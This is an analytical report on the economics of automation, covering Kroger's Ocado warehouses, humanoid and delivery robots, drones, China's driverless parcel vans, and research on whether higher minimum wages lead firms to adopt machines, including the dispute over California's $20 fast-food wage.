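Kroger, a US supermarket chain, had too few orders to keep some of its automated warehouses busy. In 2018 it agreed with Ocado, a British online grocer that sells its technology to other retailers, to build up to 20 robotic warehouses. In an Ocado warehouse, robots drive across the top of a large grid, lift crates of groceries from the stacks below and bring them to a person or a robotic arm that picks the items. Kroger opened eight of the warehouses. In November 2025 it announced that it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and take a charge of about $2.6 billion. It moved more orders to its shops and to delivery companies such as Instacart.

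Kroger kept using the robots where demand was denser, and it did not say that they had failed to pick groceries. Its problem was closer to Sweetgreen's, because an expensive machine stood partly idle. In an invented example, an automated warehouse costs $20 million a year more than picking in shops that the chain already owns, but saves half an hour of labour per order, worth $10. The warehouse needs about 38,500 orders a week to match the cost of picking in shops. With 20,000 orders a week, it costs the chain about $9.6 million a year more, however well the robots work.

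Distance makes this harder, because a large warehouse has to serve a wide area to get enough orders, so its vans drive farther between customers. A shop is usually close to the people who buy from it. Ocado's home market in southern England has many more households within reach of each warehouse than most of Kroger's regions do. Steady demand also matters, because a supermarket can send shop staff back to the tills on a quiet day but still has to pay for the robots.

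### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots could in theory work in existing warehouses without new belts or shelves, but firms have mostly used them for one of the simplest jobs, moving plastic crates. Amazon has tested Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility Robotics. GeekWire lists unloading trailers among Digit's possible future uses.

Digit's best-known commercial job is at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where it started work in mid-2024. Agility announced in November 2025 that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 crates, or roughly 270 per working day over about 17 months. A person moving one crate every 20 seconds could move that many in an hour and a half. The daily average may understate what the robots could do by the end of that period, because they probably worked short hours in the early months.

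Another company, Humanoid, reported in January 2026 that its robot, which has a human-like upper body on wheels, had moved 60 crates an hour at a Siemens factory in Germany, with a success rate above 90 per cent. If a person takes 20 seconds to move a crate, the robot does 20 minutes of that person's work each hour. If it failed six times an hour and each failure took a worker two minutes to fix, the net saving would be eight minutes. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and both are for a task that an ordinary conveyor or wheeled robot often does faster. For now, the human shape helps mainly in buildings where the owner cannot install anything else.

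### Which explanation fits which task

Technical limits explain well why Amazon automated carrying before picking. Machines first moved shelves with identical bases, then sealed packages, and have only begun to handle loose products in crowded bins. Similarly, Walmart automated storage and retrieval sooner because it dealt in boxes. Pay cannot explain Amazon's order, because its ordinary warehouse workers start on the same wage whichever task they do.

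Labour costs explain more about where firms use the machines that already work. Sorting machines are common in large hubs and rare in Amazon's delivery stations, although the parcels are the same. Kroger closed robotic warehouses that had too few orders and kept others. In both cases, the decision depended on how many hours of work each machine could save.

The evidence that firms mainly rearrange work is mixed. Many warehouse workers have moved from walking to picking at a fixed station, and some from picking to maintenance, but Amazon projects that its Shreveport and Stone Mountain sites will need much less labour overall to handle the same volume. Rearrangement describes the years after 2012 better than it describes those plans.

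The obstacle to automating stowing is shifting from technology to economics. Vulcan is already nearly as fast as a person, so the remaining questions are how often it drops items and how many people it needs around it. One of those people takes each item out of its crate and checks it before the robot begins, and someone will have to handle every item this way until a machine can do that too.

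## Can goods reach the door without a courier?

The delivery machines in use in 2026 do the travelling part of a courier's trip well, but they mostly rely on people to collect the goods, find the entrance and complete the handover. A worker at the shop or depot loads the machine, and the customer usually comes out to meet it.

| Vehicle | Collecting | Travelling | Finding the entrance | Handing over |
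|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot | Shop staff load it | Robot, with remote help | Stops at the kerb or the ground floor | Customer unlocks the lid and takes the bag |
| Drone | Staff load the package | Drone, with a remote pilot on watch | Flies to an open spot such as a yard | Lowers or drops the package, and the customer fetches it |
| Driverless van | Depot staff load it | Van, with remote help | Usually follows a fixed route to a pickup point | Station staff or customers take the parcels out |

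Someone still has to spend time on the steps that robots don't do. If a restaurant sends out 40 orders a day by robot and a worker needs a minute to carry each one outside, the crew takes on 40 minutes of work a day that couriers used to do.

### Pavement robots

A pavement robot is a lidded box on wheels that travels at roughly walking or jogging pace. Its cameras and other sensors detect people, kerbs and traffic, and its software steers around them. The Estonian-American company Starship Technologies has the largest fleet. Its robots carry about 10 kilograms and can deliver up to two miles away in under half an hour, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*.

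Starship had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries when it passed 10 million deliveries in April 2026, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). Starship reports that its running total rose from 7.1 million deliveries in 2024 to 9.6 million in 2025. That is about 2.5 million deliveries in a year, or only 2.3 per robot per day for a fleet of 3,000. The fleet was probably smaller for much of 2025, and many of the robots work on university campuses that empty in the holidays, so a robot at a busy site must make far more. The average is still low, which matters a great deal for the cost of a trip.

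These totals are tiny compared with those of a large delivery platform. DoorDash, the biggest in the United States, reported nearly 2.6 billion orders in 2024, or about 7 million a day. Starship made about one delivery in 2025 for every thousand of those orders. All its deliveries since it was founded in 2014 equal about a day and a half of DoorDash orders at the 2024 rate.

Serve Robotics, which carries meals for Uber Eats and DoorDash in US cities, says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots. In the second quarter of 2026, an average of 792 a day were making deliveries, including indoor robots in hospitals, and each was available for about 12 hours a day, according to Serve Robotics (2026). Serve Robotics (2025) had projected tenfold revenue growth for 2026. Ten times its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 alone would have been nearly $18 million, but in August 2026 the company cut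 its forecast for the year to between $9 million and $10 million. It blamed lower volume from Uber Eats. A shortage of robots can't have caused the shortfall, because more than half of those deployed were not making deliveries on an average day.

Other operators are harder to measure. Avride, which carries Uber Eats orders in Arlington, Virginia, said it had added robots there but would not say how many (ARLnow, *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift*, 2026). DoorDash unveiled its own robot, Dot, in September 2025. Dot carries up to 30 pounds and can use roads and cycle lanes at up to 20 miles an hour, so it can reach more customers than a robot that keeps to the pavement.

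DoorDash also owns the British platform Deliveroo, which chose robots from the Californian company Coco Robotics for London's Canary Wharf and five other places. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reports that the robots will take short, low-margin trips while riders focus on longer ones. Deliveroo expects people to remain involved in most orders, according to TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon*.

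### One operator, twenty robots

When a robot meets a problem it can't solve, such as a blocked path, it stops and calls a remote operator, who looks through its cameras and drives it past the obstacle. How much labour the system saves depends on how many robots each operator can look after.

The most detailed figures come from Baemin, a South Korean delivery platform whose owner, Woowa Brothers, has used robots to deliver groceries from one shop in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the company had more than 20 of these robots, with a delivery radius of about 2.5 kilometres, and that they covered 99.2 per cent of their distance without human help. The percentage refers to distance, not to journeys as the title says. On a three-kilometre round trip, the remaining 0.8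 per cent is 24 metres, about enough to cross a wide road, so an operator could be helping on every trip.

The staffing ratio is more informative. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, and operators step in about one-eighth as often per delivery. Woowa Brothers attributes the change partly to a new monitoring system that alerts operators only when a robot needs them, so they no longer watch every screen. If an operator with 20 robots must be free half the time so that robots don't queue for help, each robot can get only 90 seconds of attention an hour.

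In the United States, Serve says new driving software cut operator interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than half (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). The drop in interventions is hard to interpret without knowing how often operators stepped in before. Starship Technologies calls its robots 99 per cent autonomous but doesn't specify whether that means distance, time or trips.

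Delivery robots get some of their help from strangers. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot free. A company's intervention rate would not normally include this help, although a courier does this kind of work alone.

### Drones

Delivery drones fly over pavements, traffic and stairs, but carry only light loads. Wing, owned by Google's parent company, uses drones that carry a few pounds at about 60 miles an hour and lower the package on a line while they hover. Drones from Zipline, another American company, lower a small steerable container that holds up to eight pounds. Amazon's Prime Air drones carry up to five pounds and drop the package from a few metres up. All of them need an open patch of ground, so a house with a garden suits them far better than a fourth-floor flat.

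Zipline said in January 2026 that it had passed 2 million deliveries, many of them medical supplies in Africa, and Wing said it had passed 750,000. Together, these lifetime totals equal less than half a day of DoorDash orders. Wing has said one pilot can watch up to 32 of its drones. The pilots supervise software that flies the route by itself, unlike an operator who steers a robot around a parked van.

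In the United States, the law is a more immediate obstacle than supervision. Ordinary rules require a drone's pilot or an observer to keep it in sight, so companies need special approval to deliver farther away. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would make such flights routine. It published the proposal on August 7, 2025, almost a year late, and Congress gave the agency 16 months from then to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, four days before the deadline, the final rule was still with the federal office that reviews new regulations, where it had been since July 10.

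The most disputed part of the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, and Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions. The agency has kept expanding its trials, and in August it announced up to eight new participants in a programme for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026). Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* see the rule as a starting point for commercial growth. Drones would still need launch sites, customers with suitable gardens and neighbours who tolerate the noise. Residents of College Station, Texas, complained about noise from Amazon's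 drones in 2024, and the company stopped flying there the next year.

### What one trip costs

Most of a robot's costs are the same each day however much it delivers, so

cost per trip = (vehicle + upkeep + supervision, all per day) ÷ trips per day

In an invented example, a pavement robot costs about $6,600 and lasts three years, or $6 a day. Charging, repairs, insurance and the people who fetch broken robots add $14 a day. An operator who costs $25 an hour watches the robots for 12 hours a day. If the operator watches 20 robots, supervision adds $15 per robot, for a total of $35. If the operator can manage only three, as Baemin's once did, supervision adds $100 per robot, for a total of $120.

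| Trips per robot per day | Cost per trip, 20 robots per operator | Cost per trip, 3 robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $14.00 | $48.00 |
| 5 | $7.00 | $24.00 |
| 10 | $3.50 | $12.00 |
| 20 | $1.75 | $6.00 |

Whether a robot is cheaper than a courier depends partly on local courier pay. New York City sets a minimum for app couriers, which was $21.44 an hour before tips from April 2025. At that rate, a courier who completes two and a half deliveries an hour costs the platform $8.58 per delivery. In places without a minimum, DoorDash says its base pay starts at $2 per delivery, so $3 is a reasonable figure for a short trip. If one operator oversees 20 robots, each robot must make five trips a day to cost less per delivery than the New York courier, and 12 to cost less than the $3 courier. If one operator oversees only three robots, those thresholds rise to 14 and 40 trips a day.

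The difference in pay is larger than it looks to the customer, because tips make up much of a courier's income where platforms pay little. A robot there saves the customer the tip, but saves the platform only the $3 it would have paid the courier. New York's hourly pay floor covers time spent waiting for orders as well as time on trips, so a platform that gives some orders to robots saves the full $8.58 only if it also cuts the hours that couriers spend logged in.

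Twelve trips a day is a demanding target because people mostly want meals at lunch and dinner. Starship's robots drove about 6 million kilometres for their 2.5 million deliveries in 2025, or 2.4 kilometres per delivery including the empty return. That takes at least 25 minutes at walking pace, so a robot could make 12 trips a day if orders came steadily.

Starship Technologies claims that its robots already cost $3 to $4 less per delivery than a rider, and it aims to bring the cost down to about $1 per delivery in the long run. The company does not specify which riders or sites it is comparing. At the fleet average of 2.3 trips a day, a robot would have to cost less than $20 a day to run to match New York's $8.58 per delivery, and less than $12 a day to be $3.50 cheaper per delivery. The claim is more believable for a busy campus than for the fleet as a whole.

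Judging by Serve's accounts, $35 a day looks optimistic for a young company. In the second quarter of 2026, Serve had direct costs of $12.0 million and revenue of $3.2 million. Those costs come to about $167 a day for each of its 792 active robots. They include its software business but exclude research and a further $7.9 million listed as operations. At that rate, a robot needs about 20 trips a day to undercut the New York courier and 56 to undercut a $3 courier, or one every 13 minutes while it is available.

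Advertising on the robots helps to fill the gap, and made up nearly half of Serve's food delivery revenue in the quarter. The owner can earn money from a robot without saving any labour, as a restaurant can from a kiosk that increases sales of fries.

A drone can make more trips because it flies fast and straight. If one costs $200 a day to run (another invented figure) and completes a trip in ten minutes, it needs 24 trips, or four hours of flying, to beat the New York price. To beat a price of $3, it would have to fly for 11 hours.

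### China's driverless vans

China has the world's largest driverless delivery fleet, but the vans mostly don't go to front doors. The fleet reached 47,000 vans in the first quarter of 2026, up from around 10,000 in 2024, according to industry figures cited by BCCCI. Zelos operated 25,000 of them and Neolix 17,000. An official count at the end of 2024 gave only "more than 6,000", so the exact growth rate is unclear, but growth was fast from either starting figure.

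These vans have no driver's cab, stay under 40 kilometres an hour and usually repeat a fixed route. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) describes one in Foshan, in southern China. A courier loads bags of parcels into a Neolix van about the size of a golf cart and taps "depart" on his phone. The van takes about 20 minutes to drive three kilometres through traffic to a neighbourhood parcel station. Couriers used to do this run on electric three-wheelers and needed at least two trips to move 1,000 parcels. The outlet's manager estimates that the cost of the transfer has fallen by about 30 per cent and the time couriers spend on it by about 40 per cent.

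In *The Vans That Beat the Robotaxis*, Tech Buzz China (2025) estimates a larger saving. It compares an electric van and driver, at about ¥9,600 a month, with a driverless van on subscription, at about ¥3,766. At 30,000 parcels a month, that is ¥0.32 a parcel with a driver and less than ¥0.13 (under two US cents) without one. Both estimates can be right, because an outlet whose couriers made the run on three-wheelers had less to save than one with a dedicated van and driver. In Yicai's *China’s Courier Hubs Embrace Driverless Delivery Amid Rising Costs, Producer Discounts*, one station head puts the van's cost at ¥0.06 a parcel, 62 per cent below a human courier's. People still load the vans, and another station head in the article says the vans need human help at some stages.

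On Tech Buzz China's figures, the subscription pays for itself if it replaces about two-fifths of the monthly work of a driver and van. A depot that needs a driver for only two hours of an eight-hour day would save ¥2,400 a month, so keeping its three-wheeler would be cheaper. The subscription therefore saves money only on busy routes. In Wuhan, three vans serving five stations carry 5,000 to 6,000 orders a day and save ¥15,000 to ¥20,000 a month.

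The vans' share of deliveries is harder to calculate than Starship's. More than 20 vans at one station in Hangzhou each carry at least 1,500 parcels a day, according to China Daily. If all 47,000 vans did the same, they would move about 70 million parcels a day. China's couriers handled 180 billion parcels in the first 11 months of 2025, according to China Daily's *Nation's express delivery sector processing over 6,200 parcels per second* (2025). That is about 540 million a day, of which the vans would carry about 13 per cent. The true share is probably much lower, since many vans are less busy and Neolix makes over half its sales outside parcel delivery, according to EVMagz's *Neolix expands autonomous logistics offering with robovan portfolio and AI fleet platform*. Even 1.3 per cent would be more than ten times the robots' share of one in a thousand, although the vans do only one leg of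 each parcel's journey.

### Why the vans spread faster than the robots

A van spreads its daily cost over hundreds of parcels per run, whereas a pavement robot carries one order and drives back empty. The van's run is also easier because trained staff meet it at both ends, it repeats a route that engineers have already checked, and it never has to find a customer's entrance. Arriving ten minutes late matters less too, because the van isn't carrying hot meals.

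Prices then fell far enough for ordinary courier outlets to buy vans. A van now costs roughly ¥50,000, or about $7,000, according to Tech Buzz China. Lu (2025) reports in *Chinese Couriers Buy More Self-Driving Vans as Product Prices Fall* that couriers took delivery of around 15,000 vans in the first seven months of 2025, more than 60 per cent of them after price cuts in the second quarter. Buyers were also under pressure from a price war that had cut profit margins at the largest parcel firms, according to KrASIA's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain*. China Post, the state-owned carrier, has ordered 7,000 vans over four years, according to Bai in *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead*.

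Official permission to use public roads also mattered, and more than 100 Chinese cities have granted it to the vans. Tech Buzz China notes that tighter local rules or scattered demand would quickly reduce the savings.

In *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026), Neolix's executive president, Will Zhao, instead emphasises ageing workforces and rising wages: "This is a labour story before it's a technology story." Zhao sells the vans, but some evidence supports his view. China's parcel volume grew 88-fold between 2008 and 2023, while its courier workforce grew only tenfold. This doesn't prove a shortage, because each courier can handle many more parcels by leaving them at a station for customers to collect.

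High wages cannot be the main reason for China's lead in driverless vans. A van and driver there cost ¥9,600 a month, or about $1,400, which would pay a US light-truck driver on the median wage for about a week and a half. American firms would save far more for each driver they replaced, yet their driverless fleets are much smaller. US parcel drivers usually take parcels from the depot to each address, so there are fewer short runs between fixed points that a driverless van could take over.

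Some driverless vans do meet customers. China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026) describes a resident of Qingdao, China, who scanned a code on the side of a van and took out her own beer and sausage, at ¥9.9 a delivery. In Phoenix, Arizona, DoorDash has sent some orders in Waymo robotaxis, and the customer comes out and opens the boot with an app. A full-sized car is an expensive way to carry one bag, but the trip costs less if the car would otherwise be waiting for a passenger.

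### The last few metres

Seoul is difficult for delivery robots because so many people live in blocks of flats. Baemin's robots stop on the ground floor. Kim Byung-oh, head of Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory, said that nearly 60 per cent of customers pick up their order within a minute, but that having to come down puts some people off even when delivery is free (Jeon, 2026, *Robot Delivery Will Go Mainstream in Two to Three Years*). If people won't walk to the lobby to save a delivery fee, the robot makes fewer trips a day and each trip costs more.

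Kim says that robots can already ride lifts and open lobby doors. The hard part is getting permission and installing equipment in each building, whereas a courier can just press the buzzer. The doors and lifts come from different manufacturers, several companies have to cooperate and residents may have to pay. Baemin's rival Yogiyo has been testing delivery to individual flats in one Seoul complex since late 2025, and has extended it to about 130 restaurants and cafés within 1.2 kilometres (Jeon, 2026, *Ding-Dong in 25 Minutes Even in the Rainy Season*). Neolix faces the same problem in Singapore, and says it has brought in a specialist company to get goods from the road through buildings to the doorstep (Neolix, 2026).

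Wheeled robots can handle some bad weather. Baemin's robots kept their average delivery time at about 25 minutes through July's rainy season. Kim wants them to work in storms and take the orders that riders turn down, which would mostly add to the supply of couriers rather than replace it. High winds stop drones sooner than wheeled robots. Locked compartments and cameras deter theft, and anyone who breaks in usually gets only a meal, though the damage may cost the robot's owner thousands of dollars.

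Objections from people on the pavement may be harder to overcome. San Francisco tightly restricted delivery robots in 2017, and Toronto banned them from its pavements in 2021. A widely viewed video from Los Angeles shows a Serve robot repeatedly getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter. According to Rojas, the company said that no remote operator was driving, and that a system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had blocked him instead. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes some cities' efforts to strike deals in which robot firms share data or pay fees towards pavement repairs.

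Speed rules can also affect how many trips a delivery robot can make. South Korea limits robots heavier than 100 kilograms to 10 kilometres an hour. According to Jeon and *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026), Woowa Brothers made its latest model 8 per cent lighter, which brought it under the weight threshold and raised its permitted speed to 15 kilometres an hour. The higher speed can shorten each trip, so the robot can make more of them.

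### Which explanation fits delivery

Technical limits explain which delivery steps machines have taken over. Machines travel along pavements, roads and flight paths, while people still do nearly all the work inside buildings, as roboticists would expect. In Seoul, though, the remaining difficulty has more to do with the thousands of doors and lifts that others own than with the robot itself.

Cost better explains why some of these vehicles have spread and others have not. Vans and pavement robots use similar sensors and software, but a van moves hundreds of parcels at a time, and van sales jumped when prices fell. Minimum pay for couriers helps the robots by raising the price they have to beat, from about $3 to more than $8 in the New York example. Raising each robot's trips from two a day to ten helps much more, because it cuts the cost of a trip by four-fifths. Drones are a partial exception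 to all three explanations, because their growth in the United States also depends on a rule that the FAA has not finished.

Robots also shift some of the work to other people. Shop staff load them, customers walk down to meet them, and operators steer them when they run into trouble. The Foshan manager says his couriers use the time they save to collect parcels and deliver to doors, and in Wuhan the number of parcels collected grew by 20 to 30 per cent after the vans arrived. If that pattern holds, the vans will mainly let parcel firms grow without hiring as many couriers. App couriers have less protection, because a platform that gives a short trip to a robot doesn't have to find the rider other work.

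## Do higher minimum wages bring in machines?

A higher minimum wage makes labour more expensive without changing what machines cost or what they can do, so it is close to an experiment on the view that labour costs drive automation. If that view is right, owners for whom a machine was almost worth buying should buy one when wages rise. Factories do seem to respond this way, as do some mid-sized restaurant and hotel firms, but McDonald's restaurants did not when they installed kiosks. California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers should be the best test, but economists have mostly studied its effect on jobs, which doesn't show whether restaurants automated.

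### Kiosks at McDonald's

*Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2021) uses phone interviews with about 10,000 US McDonald's restaurants a year from 2016 to 2020, 71 to 80 per cent of the chain. Interviewers asked about basic crew pay, the price of a Big Mac and, from 2017, whether customers could order on a touch screen. The share of restaurants with touch screens rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 73 per cent in 2020. States and cities raised their minimum wages more than 150 times during the survey period, so the study could compare many restaurants with and without a wage rise.

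Kiosks did not arrive sooner where the minimum wage went up, which suggests that labour costs did not drive the change. In the year-by-year comparison, a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage made a restaurant about 1.7 percentage points less likely to install kiosks that year, though this estimate is uncertain. Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2010, when they assume no restaurant had kiosks, with 2020, and found an effect very close to zero. Given the margin of error in that second comparison, a 10 per cent rise could have added at most about 0.6 percentage points to the share of restaurants with kiosks.

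McDonald's restaurants mostly covered the higher wages by raising prices. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage raised crew pay by about 7 per cent and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4 per cent. Ashenfelter and Jurajda calculate that this price increase was enough to recover most or all of the extra cost. They found no effect on how many restaurants opened or closed, whereas Aaronson and colleagues, whose putty-clay model explains why existing kitchens change slowly, had found increases in both. Only about 1 per cent of McDonald's restaurants open or close in a year, so the chain is a poor place to look for this effect.

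### Robots in factories

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, and four co-authors found in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increases manufacturers' robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent relative to the mean. That is a modest change if few firms buy robots. For example, if one firm in 100 would otherwise have bought one (an invented figure), the rise would increase that to 1.08 in 100.

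*Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how researchers measured this. They followed about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 and used customs records to see when each firm began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. The most convincing test compares firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages. That comparison gives an increase of 8.4 per cent. The customs records would miss a firm that bought its robots from a dealer in the United States, but that would create a false link between minimum wages and robots only if such purchases were more common where minimum wages were low.

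Studies in other countries have found similar results. Lichtenberg cites research in Turkey, where medium and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5 per cent in 2016. Lichtenberg also cites research in Germany, which introduced a minimum wage in 2015. The plants most likely to adopt robots afterwards were those with many workers in simple manual jobs. In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues found that higher minimum wages increased robot adoption between 2001 and 2012, especially in large firms and in industries with a lot of routine work.

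The Chinese firms that adopted robots later employed more people. A wage rise can therefore bring in machines without reducing employment at the firms that buy them, although their competitors may lose business and jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not measure employment. One of them, Robert Seamans, stresses in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful".

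### Why factories and McDonald's can differ

A firm with one factory decides for itself whether to buy a robot, so the local minimum wage is a direct factor in the decision. McDonald's promoted kiosks to its US franchisees as a group and offered to help pay for them, so the kiosks were likely to arrive in Texas and California at about the same time, regardless of wage changes. Kiosks were also expected to raise sales, which would make them worth having even where labour was cheap.

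A wage rise changes an owner's decision only if the machine was already close to paying for itself. The voice ordering system in the earlier example costs a hypothetical $30,000 a year. To pay for itself, it has to save 36 hours of work a week at $16 an hour, but only 29 at $20. Raising the wage from $16 to $20 therefore changes the decision only for restaurants that would save between 29 and 36 hours a week. A restaurant that would save 50 hours would buy the system at either wage. If kiosks paid for themselves through higher sales at nearly every McDonald's, a wage rise would have changed the decision at hardly any of them.

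Factories could also choose from robots that already did repetitive work reliably. Where no such machine exists, as with wrapping a burrito, employers cannot respond to a wage rise by installing one. The factory results are good evidence that labour costs affect automation when reliable machines are available, but they are a poor guide to how many machines a fast-food kitchen would buy.

### Computers in mid-sized firms

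Dai and Qiu (2024), in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, provide some direct evidence from services. They examined 13 state minimum wage increases of at least 25 cents an hour between 2014 and 2017. They compared shops, hotels and restaurants in border counties with similar businesses across the border, in states that had not changed their minimum wage. Information technology budgets in hotels and food service rose by 28.7 per cent relative to their earlier average. The 11.1 per cent increase in retail could have been due to chance.

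Nearly all of the response came from firms with 50 to 499 employees. Dai and Qiu detected none in smaller firms, which may not have had the money. They also detected none in larger firms, which is consistent with the result for McDonald's. They suggest that large firms can absorb higher wages by moving money between sites. They also note that companies such as McDonald's and Wendy's may decide on technology centrally. In that case, a wage rise in one state could lead to new equipment on both sides of the border, and a comparison across the border would not detect the effect.

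To check for this, Dai and Qiu tested whether sites in states with no minimum wage change increased their budgets faster if their parent firm also operated in a state where the minimum wage had changed. They found almost no difference. But the margin of error is so wide that the true difference could be larger than the main effect they report, so central decisions could still explain why large firms seem not to respond.

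An IT budget is also a loose measure of automation, because it covers printers, network equipment and technical support as well as software that might replace a cashier. Dai and Qiu found that the typical site bought two extra personal computers. The response varied widely between states. Budgets rose in nine of the 13 cases but fell in Maine, which had the largest wage increase. If labour costs were the main influence, Maine should have had one of the largest rises.

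### Which low-paid jobs shrink

Most economists who study this question have had no data on machines, so they look at which jobs decline after a minimum wage rise. If the losses are concentrated in jobs that machines could do, they infer that machines are responsible.

Using US survey data from 1980 to 2015, Lordan and Neumark (2018) estimate in *People versus Machines* that raising the minimum wage by $1 reduces the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by 0.43 percentage points, or about four in every thousand. In manufacturing, the estimated reduction is 0.99 points. Low-skilled people who had been in automatable jobs were also more likely to be unemployed in the period after an increase. The manufacturing result agrees with later evidence on factory robots. The small overall effect suggests that most automatable low-paid jobs remain after an ordinary increase.

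The type of routine work also matters. Aaronson and Phelan found in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2017) that between 1999 and 2009, minimum-wage rises reduced employment in jobs that consist mainly of routine mental tasks, such as entering orders and taking payment, but not in jobs made up of routine manual tasks. In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), they extended the analysis to 2018 and found that the losses had spread to manual jobs. The total loss linked to routine work was twice as large as in the earlier decade.

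Growth in jobs that involve dealing with people offset part of the loss of routine jobs. Aaronson and Phelan give the example of a café that replaces its cashiers with kiosks or an app, uses the space behind the counter to make more coffee, and hires more people to prepare it. Before the financial crisis this growth made up for the loss, but afterwards it may not have been enough.

In these findings, wages affected the timing of automation, as the labour-cost view predicts, but at first only for the mental tasks that machines could already do, as the technical view predicts. However, neither pair of economists observed a machine. A restaurant that closes its counter early to save wages also employs fewer cashiers, which can look much like automation in occupational data.

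### California raises the minimum to $20

California's governor signed AB 1228 on September 28, 2023, according to ECJ's *California Enacts Fast Food Bill with $20 Minimum Wage*. From April 1, 2024, the law required fast-food chains with roughly 60 or more restaurants nationwide to pay at least $20 an hour. The minimum for most other workers in the state was $16. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, calculates that $20 is about 77 per cent of California's median hourly wage. Earlier state minimums had reached between 42 and 62 per cent, according to Altiorem's summary of his paper, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*.

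The legal minimum rose by 25 per cent, but average fast-food pay rose by only 7 or 8 per cent relative to other states. Some Californian cities already had higher minimums, and the industry figures include small chains and independent restaurants that the law does not cover. Dube's breakdown by firm size supports this. Pay rose by between 10.4 and 11.8 per cent in firms with at least 500 employees but by no more than 2.4 per cent in the smallest, a difference that is hard to explain except by the law.

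### The dispute over jobs

Economists disagree about whether the law reduced employment. In July 2025, Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, estimated that it had reduced employment by about 18,000 jobs, or around 3 per cent, in its first year. Their revised paper, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), adds another year of data and uses two official datasets. It estimates that after one year, employment was 3 per cent lower in one dataset and 1.5 per cent lower in the other than it would have been without the law. After two years, the estimated reduction was about 3.5 per cent in both.

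The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) shows the larger first-year fall. It uses the unemployment insurance reports that nearly all employers file, and counts everyone on the payroll during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The other dataset, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), links each worker's records from one quarter to the next, so it also shows how many people start and leave jobs.

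Dube uses the same two sources and finds a much smaller effect. He expresses it as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent rise in the pay of the workers affected. His 32 estimates run from −0.29 to +0.26, so a 7 per cent pay rise would change employment by between −2 per cent and nearly +2 per cent. A 3.5 per cent fall in employment with an 8 per cent pay rise would be an elasticity of about −0.44, well outside his range.

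Much of the difference comes from what each side compares California with. Clemens and colleagues first compared California's fast-food employment with that of the rest of the country, then adjusted for earlier trends and for how other Californian industries had fared. Both adjustments made the loss larger. Dube compares California with 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 still applies to fast food. A simple comparison shows a 1.4 per cent fall in employment. He prefers to weight the states so that their average employment matched California's before the law, which reduces the fall to 0.3 per cent, indistinguishable from zero.

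The weighted average depends heavily on two states, Idaho (61 per cent) and Utah (22 per cent). If fast-food employment in Idaho had dropped by 2 per cent for some local reason, the average would have dropped by about 1.2 per cent, enough to hide a loss of that size in California. Matching past trends makes such a coincidence less likely but cannot rule it out. The comparison that Clemens and colleagues use relies less on any one state because it covers many more, but it includes some whose fast-food industries were already following a different trend from California's.

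### Fewer people leaving

Before the law, 25 to 30 per cent of fast-food workers left their jobs in a typical quarter. Dube finds that this rate fell by three to six percentage points, which both sides have to explain. He thinks the drop reflects employers' power over wages. If workers cannot easily find better jobs nearby, a restaurant can pay less than it otherwise would and put up with constant resignations. Forcing it to pay more then reduces resignations, and the restaurant may not need to cut jobs.

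Dube argues that lower turnover also distorts the QCEW. If one worker leaves on Monday and another starts on Wednesday, the restaurant pays two people for one post in the same pay period, and the census counts both. When fewer people leave, the count falls even if the number of posts stays the same. If restaurants pay every two weeks and replace leavers immediately, a drop in turnover of three to six percentage points a quarter would lower the count by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. That could explain some, but not most, of the 3 per cent fall after one year.

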